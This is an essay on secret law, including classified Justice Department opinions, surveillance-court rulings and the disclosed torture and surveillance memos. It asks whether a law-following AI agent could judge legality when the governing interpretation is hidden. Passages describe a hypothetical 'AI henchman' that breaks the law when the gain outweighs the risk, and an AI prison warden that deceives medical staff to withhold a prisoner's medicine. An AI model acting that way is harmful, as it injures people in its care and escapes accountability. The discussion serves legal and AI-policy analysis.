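# Secret law and classified legal opinions: can an AI judge what is lawful when the governing interpretation is hidden?

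## What is secret law, and why does it matter for an AI built to follow the law?

Secret law consists of legal rules and authoritative interpretations that govern what officials do but that the government classifies or otherwise withholds from the public. In the United States, most of it concerns national security. It includes opinions by Justice Department lawyers, rulings of a surveillance court, presidential directives, parts of statutes and the internal rules of intelligence agencies. Lawyers and civil-liberties groups have argued about it for decades, mainly as a problem for democracy. It has recently become a problem for AI policy too, because one proposal for keeping governments in check is to design their AI agents to refuse unlawful orders, and such agents need some way to tell what the law is.

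One of these agents might work for an intelligence agency, searching databases and writing reports on a classified network. An officer tells it, without providing a court order, to compile files on two hundred named citizens, covering whom they phone, where they travel, and which groups they belong to. The agent replies that published law appears to forbid this, and the officer answers that the lawyers have approved it. The approval is supposedly a memorandum in a part of the network that the agent has no permission to open. From the information it has, the agent can't tell whether the memorandum relies on a sound exception that depends on facts it hasn't seen, whether the memorandum is poor legal work, or whether the officer is bluffing.

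### An agent that refuses unlawful orders

The design in this example comes from legal scholarship. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the law should place duties directly on AI agents and require developers to build agents that keep to those duties. It uses "AI agents" to mean systems that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. A law-following AI is loyal to its principal, the person or body that gives it instructions, but only within the law. A later report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives the working definition, which is an agent that refuses both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones.

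A law-following AI differs from what O'Keefe and colleagues call an AI henchman. Both are loyal, but the henchman, though it often obeys the law, does so only because breaking it might bring trouble on its principal. They compare it to a drug smuggler who keeps scrupulously to the speed limit. The henchman breaks the law once the expected gain exceeds the expected trouble. Outsiders are unlikely to discover a classified programme, so a henchman has less reason to obey the law there than almost anywhere else. A law-following agent has as much reason to obey as before, but secrecy gives it less information about what the law forbids.

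O'Keefe and colleagues care most that agents obey the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law. They do not want agents to obey every law perfectly, and they accept that an agent might sometimes take an action it judges possibly illegal. They are most confident in their proposal for agents that do government work, and they give two main reasons.

One is that the penalties that restrain human officials don't work on software. An AI agent can't be imprisoned or sued as an official who violates someone's rights can be, although immunity rules considerably weaken the threat of a lawsuit against officials. The article gives the example of a prison warden who withholds a prisoner's medicine out of spite, causing the prisoner to lose their sight. The prisoner can sue a human warden and will probably collect damages, since states usually pay such awards on their officials'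 behalf. If the warden is an AI agent, the prisoner has no claim, because the agent is not a "person" under the civil-rights statute, the state has immunity, and the medical staff whom the agent deceived did nothing wrong on purpose. At the 2025 workshop, few participants disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters government employees.

The other reason is political. Anyone who wants to seize or abuse power through the state needs soldiers, police and clerks to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. If loyal machines replace those people, the refusals stop, unless somebody has made the machines able to refuse.

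All this depends on the agent being able to find the law. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to ethics as a constraint partly because people broadly agree about where law comes from: the Constitution, statutes, regulations and case law. The workshop report refers to a "small set of well-specified authoritative sources". Current AI systems can read such texts and, as the 2025 article notes, use search tools to check their reasoning against material on the web. In hard cases the agent could consult human lawyers. This is a reasonable picture of most government work, but it fits the example badly. The text that decides the matter is not on the web, and the agent cannot see the answer that human lawyers have already given.

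O'Keefe and colleagues identify a related weakness. They suggest that an agent unsure of the law might predict how a court would rule, but concede that many rules binding the executive branch are unlikely ever to reach a court. An agent would have little basis for predicting rulings on those rules. They leave this problem for future research.

### Secret law and secret operations

In *The New Era of Secret Law*, a survey for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, Goitein (2016) defines law as any government pronouncement that officials treat as binding and that sets a standard for future conduct. This excludes a one-off command but includes a rule about when officials may give such commands, even if the rule carries no penalty and gives nobody a right to sue. Goitein admits that the line between law and policy is blurry. American courts ask whether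 an agency's statement appears binding or whether the agency applies it as binding, a test she calls somewhat circular.

She calls law "secret" if it is withheld from the public, even if several agencies or some members of Congress have seen the text. Her definition is broad, and she wants much more disclosure. The breadth is useful here, though, because an agent inside the government has to deal with whatever its superiors treat as binding, whether or not a philosopher would call it law.

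Secret law differs from a secret operation carried out under public law. A 1968 federal statute, which anyone can read, sets out when police may tap a telephone in a criminal investigation. The police have to keep secret which telephones they are currently tapping, but an agent ordered to help with a tap can still check whether the order meets the statute's conditions. If the government has a classified interpretation of the statute, the agent can still check the order against the public text, but it may be applying a rule that its superiors no longer follow.

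Goitein argues that hidden rules are worse than hidden acts because a bad rule keeps authorising operations until someone revises it, whereas a single bad operation may end within days. When only a handful of officials know the rule, hardly anyone can object to it. She also cites the legal scholar Heidi Kitrosser's argument that the US Constitution permits secrecy in how the executive carries out a law but not in the law itself.

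In practice the two kinds of secrecy overlap, because government lawyers write classified opinions about particular operations and mix legal analysis with operational detail in the same paragraphs. In 2015 a federal district court let the CIA withhold an entire legal memorandum because the agency said it could not separate out anything meaningful to release. Goitein argues that lawyers who knew they would have to publish their legal analysis could write it to stand alone. She concedes that in a few cases the reasoning might make no sense without the sensitive facts.

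A sceptic could object that the distinction matters little, since officials can break a public law in secret and leave citizens just as ignorant. Goitein thinks officials rarely do this on any scale without first obtaining a secret legal opinion that permits it. If she is right, then when the officer in the example stands by an order that flatly contradicts the published text, such an opinion probably exists, but the agent can't treat its existence as evidence that its reasoning is good.

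Some defenders of secrecy say that only officials need to know a law that binds only officials. Goitein replies that limits on the government usually define other people's rights. A surveillance rule imposes no duty on the people being watched, but it determines how much privacy they have. The defence also has a problem when an AI agent does an official's job, because the agent must follow the rule but, in the example, cannot read it.

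Goitein finds secret law in nine areas across all three branches of government. One area is agreements with other countries. The government did not publish 807 of those it concluded between 2004 and 2014, or 42 percent. Five of the sources of secret law she identifies matter most for an agent that receives orders.

### Opinions of the Office of Legal Counsel

When a national security official says that the lawyers have approved something, those lawyers may well work in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC). A statute lets the attorney general issue controlling legal advice to the president and the agencies, and a regulation passes that power on to OLC. According to the Department of Justice's *Office of Legal Counsel* page, requests come from the president's counsel, the agencies and other parts of the department, typically on questions that are unusually complex or on which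 two agencies disagree. Private persons cannot ask OLC for advice. An assistant attorney general runs the office, and its lawyers draft the answers and review every executive order for form and legality.

The head of the office told a conference in 2015 that it gives the vast majority of its advice orally or by email rather than in signed opinions, and that this advice is just as binding on the executive branch. The officer in the example could therefore be telling the truth even if the approval was a single phone call.

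The binding force of OLC opinions rests largely on custom. Goitein cites a former head of OLC who traced it back at least to William Wirt, attorney general from 1817 to 1829. Agencies treat an opinion as settling the legal question unless a court later decides otherwise, and many national security questions never reach a court. In 2010 David Barron, the office's acting head, issued guidance instructing OLC lawyers to give their best understanding of the law, even where it frustrates the administration, rather than argue for what the administration wants to do. Former OLC lawyers have also described strong pressure to agree with the president. The best-known case of the office yielding to that pressure is the set of opinions on torture that it wrote after 2001 and later withdrew in part.

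OLC, the president, the courts and Congress can each, in principle, undo an OLC opinion. OLC can withdraw or amend it but seldom does. Trevor Morrison, a law professor who had worked there, found in 2010 that the office had later modified or repealed 5.63 percent of its legal interpretations. An agency that dislikes an opinion may ask OLC to reconsider but may not ignore it. The president can adopt a different reading, though one former acting head of OLC has written that a president who rejected the office's advice purely on policy grounds would violate a constitutional duty. A court can disagree with the opinion if a case reaches it. Congress can rewrite the statute if it learns how OLC has interpreted it.

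It is disputed how far OLC opinions bind agencies. When people have sued for the opinions under the Freedom of Information Act, the government has often argued that they are only advice given during deliberations, which the Act lets agencies keep private. That protection does not cover an agency's "working law", meaning reasoning the agency has adopted as its effective law. In a case about the FBI, the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the government. It reasoned that OLC does not set the FBI's policy, so the OLC opinion was not the FBI's working law unless the FBI had adopted it.

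Goitein thinks the court treated two decisions as one. OLC decides what the law permits, and that decision is final inside the executive branch. The agency then decides what to do within those limits. Her account matches how officials behave. An opinion that a programme is lawful does not order anyone to run it. In the example, somebody outside OLC chose to compile the files, and the officer's statement that the lawyers have approved them can mean at most that OLC found no legal bar.

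President Trump's February 2025 executive order *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* makes the president's and the attorney general's opinions on questions of law controlling for all executive-branch employees in their official duties. It also forbids employees to advance a contrary reading as the position of the United States without authorisation. The order turns a custom among lawyers into an instruction to all these employees, but it leaves the courts' power untouched. Whether it could bind an AI agent is an open question, since an agent is not an employee. O'Keefe and colleagues raise the related research question of whether Congress could require the executive branch to use law-following agents at all, if those agents would sometimes refuse to act on the president's interpretation of the law.

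Who can read an OLC opinion depends on its classification. OLC sends ordinary opinions to the office that requested them and publishes a selection. The most sensitive belong to "compartments", and only people cleared for and given access to that particular programme may read them. Even senior officials can be excluded. The Justice Department refused to show its legal justification for the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance to the agency's own general counsel. In 2011 the four lawyers who prepared the legal case for the raid that killed Osama bin Laden were not allowed to consult the attorney general. An AI agent denied access to an opinion is thus in the same position as some senior officials. Members of Congress have no regular access either. In 2013 they could review the opinion on killing an American citizen by drone, but this reportedly required President Obama's personal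 authorisation, and John Brennan, then the nominee to head the CIA, told senators that such sharing was "rather exceptional".

Nobody outside the government knows how many opinions there are. Using records the Brennan Center obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, Goitein counted at least 135 classified opinions from 1998 to 2013, about a fifth of the total she could establish. The true figure is probably higher, because she assumed that two lists overlapped wherever they might have, and because OLC keeps no single list of its most highly classified opinions. Hardly anyone but the president would have clearance to read such a list. At least 74 opinions, memoranda and letters from 2002 to 2009, on subjects such as detention, interrogation and intelligence gathering, were still entirely classified when she wrote.

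Classification accounts for only part of the secrecy. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reports in *Justice Department's "Secret Law" Still Prevalent, Documents Show* that OLC's own lists contained 535 unclassified opinions from January 1998 to March 2017. OLC had blacked out the full titles of 215 of them, or 40 percent, so the public could not learn even what those opinions were about.

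These counts are now old, and OLC does publish steadily. Its page for 2026 lists opinions on matters from magnet schools to voter data. But it can publish opinions late. An opinion on a proposed military operation in Venezuela is dated December 23, 2025, and appeared on January 13, 2026. An August 2020 opinion on using emails that a foreign adversary had hacked went online years later. An agent that searched the published opinions in the meantime would have found neither, even though officials might already have been acting on them.

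### Rulings of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) in 1978 to decide whether the government could monitor particular targets for foreign intelligence. The chief justice picks its judges from the federal trial judges. They sit in closed session and generally hear only the government. The government can appeal a loss to a three-judge court of review, but a ruling in its favor normally ends the matter because most targets never learn of the case. A company that receives an order to hand over data may contest it, but before 2013 only one was known to have tried.

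Supporters of the court compared it to a magistrate granting a search warrant, who also works in private and hears one side. Critics pointed out that a criminal search often leads to a trial, where the defence can attack the warrant in public, but foreign intelligence work seldom does. The comparison weakened further after 2004, when the government began to bring whole surveillance programmes to the court. To approve a programme that covers millions of people, a judge has to decide what the statute and the Constitution allow, rather than apply a known standard to one set of facts as with a single wiretap. Later cases then build on that decision. The ruling that let the government collect Americans' phone records in bulk was a decision of this kind.

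In the ordinary federal system, some 670 trial judges and 13 appeals courts read one another's opinions and correct one another's mistakes. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) had almost none of this scrutiny. Since 2015 it has been able to call on outside lawyers with clearances to argue another side, but it can decide in a given case that it does not need them.

Access to the court's opinions has expanded more than access to OLC's. The public had seen three of the court's surveillance decisions from 1978 until 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, leaked documents. By Goitein's 2016 survey, another 88 orders and opinions had been published. Since 2004, the attorney general has had to give copies of significant opinions to the intelligence and judiciary committees of Congress. A 2015 statute also requires the director of national intelligence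 to review such opinions for release, though the director may satisfy this duty with a redacted text or a summary. Goitein estimated that 25 to 30 significant opinions and orders from mid-2003 to mid-2013 were still classified.

Unlike an OLC opinion, which the executive's own lawyers write, a FISC ruling comes from judges, so an agent that looks to the courts for the meaning of a statute would have to give it weight. But the ruling may be just as hidden from that agent as the opinion.

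### Presidential directives and classified annexes

Presidents give binding orders in several forms. Executive orders appear in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, but most national security directives do not. The Justice Department considers these directives to have the same legal force as executive orders and to remain in effect after the president who signed them leaves office. The heads of the departments concerned receive the directives, but Congress often does not. Government auditors found in 1992 that none of the relevant committees regularly got copies, and in 2012 a senator complained that the administration would not share a directive on the future size of the nuclear arsenal.

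Goitein's figures show how few directives presidents publish when they issue them. George H. W. Bush published none of his 79, Bill Clinton 6 of 75, and George W. Bush 29 of 81. Barack Obama had published 9 of at least 41 by 2016. Some directives concern only how the government operates internally, but others affect private citizens. One set the terms on which companies may operate commercial satellites. Another, under Ronald Reagan, required former officials to submit their writings for review before publication. Congress blocked it after it became public.

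In December 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed part of an OLC opinion which held that a president who departs from an executive order does not violate it. Under that reading, the president has "modified or waived" the order and need not tell anyone, so the published text stays unchanged. An agent that checked its instructions against such an order would find a clear rule and no sign that the president had stopped following it.

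A classified annex at least leaves a trace in the statute that refers to it. Each year the intelligence committees of Congress write reports on the bills that authorise intelligence spending, and put most of the detail in a secret annex. The defence committees do the same. These reports are not law by themselves, but the bills often incorporate all or part of the annex by reference, and so purport to give it the force of a statute. Dakota Rudesill, a law professor, counted 124 such provisions in 68 statutes since 1977. Many only set budgets and staff numbers, but some go further. *The Washington Post* reported that one annex barred the government from moving the drone-strike programme from the CIA to the Defense Department.

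The committees and agencies concerned can read the annexes, but the full House and Senate generally do not vote on them, and the president does not have them readily at hand when signing the bill. Goitein therefore doubts whether they meet the Constitution's requirement that both chambers pass the same text and present it to the president. In practice, an AI agent is in a better position here than with a silently waived executive order. The public statute mentions "the classified annex", so a careful reader knows that something is missing and roughly where.

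### Agency rules and agency lawyers

Most binding rules in American government come from agencies. The Freedom of Information Act requires them to publish their general rules and interpretations in the Federal Register, with exceptions for classified material and for matters that other statutes protect. Intelligence agencies read these exceptions broadly. Goitein found that since 1994 the CIA had published nine final rules, the FBI six and the National Security Agency two. These dealt mostly with matters such as access to records and security at CIA buildings. By comparison, proposed and final rules from all agencies filled 80,000 pages in 2013.

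Staff at these agencies have to follow rules that an outsider may not be able to find, though some of the rules are not classified. The attorney general's guidelines for FBI investigations inside the United States run to 46 pages of general rules and authorities, and FBI agents need a senior official's approval to depart from them. The government has never put the guidelines in the Federal Register, and it made them public only relatively late. An AI agent working for the bureau would presumably have such a manual on the bureau's network, so in this case the secrecy harms the public more than it hinders the AI.

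Legal memoranda by an agency's own counsel are harder to deal with. They can serve as law inside the agency if it treats them as binding, but they do not bind the rest of the executive branch as OLC's opinions do, and they may have had very little scrutiny. In the 1980s, officials in the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and passed the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. According to Goitein, the affair initially rested on an opinion by the CIA's general counsel and a cursory analysis by a junior lawyer at the president's Intelligence Oversight Board, which Oliver North, the White House aide at the centre of the affair, hid in his office safe. North could have said truthfully that a lawyer had approved. The officer who wants files on two hundred citizens may be relying on a considered OLC opinion or on something closer to that cursory analysis, and may not know which.

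## What have secret legal opinions said once they were disclosed?

Leaks, lawsuits and official releases have made a few secret legal opinions public, so readers can compare the published law with how officials were interpreting it. The best-documented American cases date from the years after the September 11, 2001, attacks and concern the interrogation of prisoners, wiretapping without court orders, and the collection of telephone records.

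### The interrogation memos

A federal statute makes it a crime for anyone acting with official authority to commit torture outside the United States. The maximum sentence is twenty years in prison, or death if the victim dies. The statute defines torture as an act "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering" on a person in the offender's custody. Mental suffering counts if the harm is prolonged and comes from one of four causes, including threats of imminent death and the use of mind-altering drugs. Congress did not define "severe."

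On August 1, 2002, Jay Bybee, then head of OLC, signed a memorandum on this statute for the White House counsel. His deputy John Yoo had drafted most of it. They decided that physical pain was severe only if it matched the pain of a serious injury "such as death or organ failure". They took this wording from health benefits statutes that mention severe pain when defining a medical emergency. Mental harm had to be lasting, as in post-traumatic stress disorder. They also read "specifically intended" to mean that an interrogator who knew severe pain would follow was not guilty of torture unless causing it was his objective.

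Besides the definition, Bybee and Yoo argued that applying the statute to interrogations under the president's powers as commander in chief might be unconstitutional, and that an interrogator who violated it could plead necessity or self-defence. If they were right, the statute hardly restrained a wartime interrogation that the president wanted. In a classified memorandum to the CIA on the same day, OLC applied its reading of the statute to particular techniques, including waterboarding, and approved them based on a CIA description that interrogators did not follow.

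Even the Justice Department's ethics investigators, the Office of Professional Responsibility, struggled to see these documents, according to their 2009 report, *Investigation into the Office of Legal Counsel's Memoranda*. The investigators took up the memorandum on the torture statute in 2004 and learned only during the investigation that the CIA memorandum existed. Witnesses said they could not talk freely without revealing compartmented information, so the investigators had to get clearances and interview them again. When OLC replaced the CIA memorandum in 2005, it at first let the investigators read the new opinions but not keep copies. In 2007 they asked for a "classified addendum" that they had read about in *The New Yorker*. OLC replied that there was no addendum but that there was another classified opinion.

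*The Washington Post* revealed the memorandum on the torture statute in June 2004, after a leak. Most lawyers who commented were scathing. Cass Sunstein, then a law professor at Chicago, called it "embarrassingly weak". Two other law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, defended it as a dispassionate legal analysis that properly left morality and policy aside. Jack Goldsmith, who had taken over OLC in October 2003, withdrew the memorandum in June 2004.

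On December 30, 2004, the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) posted a replacement opinion on its website, *Legal Standards Applicable Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A*, which rejected the organ-failure standard. OLC dropped the discussion of the president's powers as "unnecessary", without deciding whether it had been wrong. In a footnote, the office said it had reviewed its earlier opinions on the treatment of detainees and did not believe that any of their conclusions would change under the new standards. The public therefore learned that OLC had abandoned its reasoning, but not which permissions remained in force.

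In May 2005 Steven Bradbury, then running OLC, signed new classified memoranda that approved the CIA's techniques, both singly and in combination. Bradbury (2005), in *Application of U.S. Obligations Under Article 16 of the Convention Against Torture*, concluded that the techniques were consistent with Article 16 of the United Nations convention, which forbids cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment that falls short of torture. But POGO's *Office of Legal Counsel Publishes New “Secret Law” Opinions* quotes his admission that OLC "cannot predict with confidence that a court would agree with our conclusion". He added that a court was unlikely ever to consider the question.

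An official could have truthfully told an agent that OLC had found the techniques lawful, and the agent would not have known how doubtful OLC was. Predicting how a court would rule, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, would not have helped the agent either. Bradbury had tried to predict that, could not do so with confidence, and approved the techniques anyway.

In April 2009, the Obama administration released the CIA memorandum of 2002 and the opinions of 2005 in response to a lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and OLC withdrew those still in force. Three months earlier, in the last days of the Bush administration, OLC had disowned the claim, made in several opinions, that Congress had no authority over the detention and interrogation of wartime prisoners.

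That July the ethics office found that Yoo and Bybee had failed to give "thorough, objective, and candid legal advice". It classed Yoo's failure as intentional misconduct and Bybee's as reckless. It also found that the flaws in the memorandum on the torture statute consistently favoured a permissive reading. Haste alone would presumably have produced some errors in the other direction. In January 2010 David Margolis, a senior career official in the department, overruled the misconduct finding. He agreed that the memoranda had serious flaws and thought both men had shown poor judgment, but he did not think the ethics office had identified a clear standard that the two men knew they were violating. His decision spared them a referral to their state bars but did not restore their reading of the statute, which OLC had already abandoned.

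### Warrantless surveillance after September 11

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which created the FISC, also made it a crime for officials to carry out electronic surveillance that no statute authorised. Congress addressed wartime in the act by allowing the government to conduct surveillance without a court order for fifteen days after a declaration of war.

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept international calls and emails that it linked to terrorism, without going to the court. He also let it collect records of telephone calls and internet messages in bulk. Yoo wrote the first OLC opinion directly supporting the programme on November 2, about a month after it began. He argued that Congress had not clearly said that it meant to restrict the president's power to order warrantless surveillance for national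 security, and that the act should therefore be read as not restricting it.

Yoo did not discuss the fifteen-day provision, which is hard to reconcile with his argument. He also left out *Youngstown* (1952), in which the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. It is the leading case on what a president may do against the wishes of Congress, and a law student would be expected to cite it.

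Nobody else at OLC could point this out, because nobody else there knew about the programme. Congress later ordered a review by the Offices of the Inspectors General (2009) of five departments and agencies. They reported that until early 2003 Yoo was the only OLC official "read in" to the programme, meaning cleared for it and given access. His superior, Bybee, was never read in. Yoo dealt directly with the White House, and the inspectors general could not establish whether the attorney general, John Ashcroft, fully knew what Yoo was advising.

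The NSA's lawyers had to advise the people running the programme without seeing the opinion. Michael Hayden, then the agency's director, later said that its three most senior lawyers had told him the programme was lawful. An AI agent that consulted them would have received a sincere answer from experienced people who had not read the legal reasoning behind the programme.

Patrick Philbin took over Yoo's role in 2003 and persuaded David Addington, the vice president's counsel, to give Goldsmith access to the programme as well. Philbin and Goldsmith found that Yoo's opinion contained legal errors and did not accurately describe some of what the NSA was doing. By March 2004 they had concluded that OLC could not support part of the programme. Ashcroft was in hospital, and his deputy James Comey, acting in his place, refused to certify the renewal due on March 11.

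On the evening of March 10 the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and the chief of staff, Andrew Card, went to Ashcroft's bedside to ask for his approval. He refused, and told them that Comey was now in charge. Bush renewed the programme the next day with Gonzales's signature in place of the attorney general's. Comey, the FBI director Robert Mueller and several others prepared to resign, and Bush then agreed to changes. The NSA stopped collecting internet records in bulk, though it resumed in July after the FISC approved it. In May Goldsmith wrote a new opinion, which relied mainly on Congress's resolution authorising the use of force after September 11.

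*The New York Times* reported the wiretapping in December 2005, but the legal reasoning took much longer to emerge. The unclassified version of the inspectors general's report, released in July 2009, criticised OLC's memoranda. The National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, was still suing to obtain those memoranda, according to its *National Security Inspectors General Release Critique of Warrantless Surveillance Program* (2009). The government released a partially declassified version of the full report only after the *Times* sued, according to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG).

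The courts never settled whether the programme had been lawful. A federal judge in Detroit ruled against it in 2006, but an appeals court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs could not show that the NSA had intercepted their own communications. In 2010 a judge in California ruled for an Islamic charity that had sued over the surveillance. An appeals court reversed that decision too, holding that the government was immune from the suit. The strongest rejection of Yoo's opinion therefore came from his successors in the same office, who read the same public statute with better information about the programme.

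### Bulk telephone records

The NSA had been collecting telephone records on the president's authority alone. In 2006 the government moved this collection under the FISC's authority, so here the secret interpretation came from judges. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the surveillance law that Congress passed after September 11, let the FBI ask the court for business records. In March 2006 Congress added a requirement that the government show reasonable grounds to believe that the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation".

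Most readers would take this to cover a suspect's phone bills, and perhaps those of people the suspect had called. Two months later the court began ordering telephone companies to hand over, every day, the records of nearly all their customers' calls. The records gave the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. By Goitein's account, the court let the government collect vast amounts of irrelevant records as long as it thought relevant ones were among them. The government argued that it could not find unknown contacts of known terrorists without a complete set of records to search.

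The court did restrict what analysts could do with the records. They could start a search only from a number they reasonably suspected was linked to terrorism, and they had to delete records after five years. But they could follow calls three steps out from that number. If every person in the chain had called 40 new people, one search would reach 40 people at the first step, 1,600 at the second and 64,000 at the third.

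By the summer of 2013, fourteen judges had approved the collection 34 times. But the court did not fully explain in writing how the statute allowed the programme until August 2013, after the public had found out about it. For the seven years before then, even a person with access to the court's files would have found very little argument to assess.

The companies that received the orders had to keep them secret. The congressional intelligence committees knew of the programme, and before Congress voted to renew the law in 2010 and 2011, the government prepared classified summaries for the other members. In 2011 the House committee did not pass the summary on to them. Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon who sat on the Senate committee, warned that year that Americans would be stunned and angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act. Secrecy rules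 prevented him from describing the interpretation. The public learned of it in June 2013, when *The Guardian* published an order to Verizon Business that Edward Snowden had leaked.

Judges outside the FISC then disagreed about the collection. In December 2013 one in Washington held that it was probably unconstitutional, and one in New York upheld it. A month later a majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, concluded that Section 215 did not authorise it. In May 2015 the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York, agreed with the board's conclusion in *ACLU v. Clapper*. The judges called the government's idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted", because the statute requires records to be relevant to an investigation and the government had, in their view, tied them only to counterterrorism in general.

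The government also argued that Congress had accepted the secret interpretation by renewing the law in 2010 and 2011. The Second Circuit rejected this argument because the public and many members of Congress had not known about the interpretation.

In June 2015 Judge Michael Mosman of the FISC allowed the collection to continue for a six-month transition. He wrote that Second Circuit decisions did not bind his court and that he disagreed with this one. The reading of "relevant" therefore had considerably more support than the organ-failure standard, which OLC abandoned after it became public. An agent instructed to follow the courts could have read every opinion on the subject without learning which court to follow.

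Congress ended the bulk collection that same month with the USA FREEDOM Act, which requires the government to request records using a specific term, such as a person's name or a telephone number. The act also created the duty to review significant FISC opinions for release. This duty covers only opinions by the FISC and its court of review, so OLC can still keep its own opinions secret. The executive branch carries out the review, so it decides how much the public reads of opinions that may criticise its own conduct. As first passed, the act set no deadline for the review.

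### Two classified interpretations in 2026

Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*, reports that the government must now publish significant opinions within 180 days. On March 17, 2026, the FISC issued one about Section 702, the part of the surveillance act that lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad, including their messages with Americans, without individual warrants. The deadline passed on September 13, and the opinion was still secret in late November, when EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, announced that it had sued for its release.

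Some of the content is known. Starks (2026), in *Senators, rights groups say Trump administration breaking law by withholding surveillance court opinion*, writes that the judge objected to tools that analysts use to filter the collected messages. The judge reportedly objected that some filtering amounts to a search for Americans' information, which is subject to extra protections, although the agencies had not counted it as one. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate Intelligence Committee had both asked for publication within 15 days, in a letter quoted by Senator Wyden's office in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*.

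Section 702 lapsed in the summer, but the collection continues under a court ruling that runs until March 2027. EPIC says the secret March opinion renewed the programme, and describes the court's order as the only legal document allowing it to continue. Starks treats the ruling that extends the programme as separate from that opinion. On either account, an agent that looked up the statute would find that it had expired and might wrongly conclude that the collection was no longer authorised.

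In *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance, Protect Americans' Rights*, Wyden (2026) told the Senate on March 10 that the government was relying on secret law under Section 702. One of his two examples was a 2024 provision that lets the government compel anyone with "access" to communications to help collect them. By his reading, it could reach people who repair cable boxes. The Biden administration promised to use the provision only in narrow circumstances, but kept those circumstances secret. Wyden does not expect the present administration to feel bound by the promise.

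He could say less about the other example. It "directly affects the privacy rights of Americans", and he had asked several administrations to declassify it. It is separate from the FISC opinion on filtering tools, which some journalists took him to mean, because he gave the speech a week before the court issued that opinion. In an April letter to colleagues, which Senator Wyden's office (2026) published, he treats the two matters separately and invites members of Congress and cleared staff to read a classified explanation. Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026) also reports, from unnamed sources, that he was referring to a different classified opinion.

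Techdirt's *The Wyden Siren Goes Off Again* compares Wyden's speech with his 2011 warning, which turned out to concern the telephone records. Goitein told Mother Jones that Wyden had been right about such claims before. His track record is a good reason to believe that a surprising interpretation exists, but it is much weaker evidence that the interpretation is wrong, since judges were still arguing over the telephone records two years after the public learned about them.

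### Germany's satellite theory

Secret interpretations of law also arise outside the United States and without an office like OLC. Article 10 of the German constitution protects the privacy of telecommunications. Published statutes specify when the foreign intelligence service, the BND, may interfere with that privacy and how it must handle personal data.

The BND intercepts satellite signals at a station in Bad Aibling, Bavaria. Its leaders took the position that German rules on the service's handling of data did not apply because it had collected this data in space, even though the antennas, staff and computers were all in Germany. This became known as the *Weltraumtheorie*, or space theory. One effect was to free the BND from statutory limits when it passed data from Bad Aibling to the NSA.

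The service did not publish the theory. Its data-protection officer knew of it and disagreed, but the BND's president, Gerhard Schindler, overruled her. The public learned of the dispute in October 2014, when she testified before a parliamentary committee investigating surveillance after the Snowden leaks. An AI agent would be in a similar position if it had read a secret interpretation, thought it was wrong, and worked for the person who adopted it.

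Later reviewers sided with her. The federal data-protection commissioner, Andrea Voßhoff, inspected Bad Aibling, rejected the theory and found serious violations of the law. Her report was confidential until the news site *netzpolitik.org* published it in 2016. That year parliament passed a statute giving the BND explicit powers to intercept foreign communications. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2020 that much of the new statute was unconstitutional, because the constitution binds German authorities even when they monitor foreigners in other countries. The court was judging the statute rather than the theory, but its ruling makes it hard to argue that a signal's location exempts the BND from German law.

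### Which opinions become public

These cases don't show that secret legal opinions are usually bad, because bad opinions are more likely to be disclosed. People leak opinions that shock them, civil-liberties groups sue for opinions they already suspect, and a new administration has most reason to release the ones it wants to repudiate. Nobody leaks or sues for an unremarkable opinion that a satellite contract is legal.

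The distortion can be large. Suppose OLC wrote 200 classified opinions and ten of them, or one in twenty, were badly wrong. If five of those ten became public, along with five of the 190 sound ones, half of the public opinions would be badly wrong. Outsiders who took that as the error rate would overestimate it by a factor of ten. The famous cases are only a handful of the 135 or more classified OLC opinions that Goitein counted.

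Some evidence comes from opinions that nobody selected for being scandalous. After POGO appealed the redaction of titles on a list of OLC opinions from early 2017, the office published four of the opinions in full in July 2018. They dealt with matters such as lobbying by former officials and whether an agency could pay for a private lawyer when its employees testified to Congress. They mostly repeated earlier decisions, and POGO's main complaint was that there had been no reason to hide them. The release shows that OLC withholds routine work, but four unclassified opinions are weak evidence about its opinions on interrogation or surveillance.

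The bias could also run the other way. An opinion can leak only if somebody with doubts has read it, which is less likely when it has few readers. For more than a year, Yoo was the only person at OLC who knew about the surveillance programme. An equally weak opinion that never got a second reader might still be in force, and it would not appear in any list of bad examples. Morrison's figure for how often OLC reverses itself doesn't give the error rate either, because OLC can repeal a sound opinion that a new administration dislikes and leave a bad one in place because nobody asks about it.

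The disclosed cases show that such failures can happen at the highest level. The head of OLC signed the torture memorandum, and federal judges signed the telephone orders. An agent could not safely assume that an interpretation was sound just because a senior lawyer or a court had adopted it.

An AI also could not assume that a hidden interpretation was permissive. In October 2011, Judge John Bates of the FISC held that part of the NSA's collection under Section 702 violated the Constitution. The government kept the ruling secret for almost two years, releasing it after the Snowden leaks. The March 2026 opinion on filtering tools also went against the agencies. In cases like these, an official who says that the classified law allows an operation may be describing the ruling the agency wanted rather than the one the court issued.

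## What can be judged while an opinion is still withheld?

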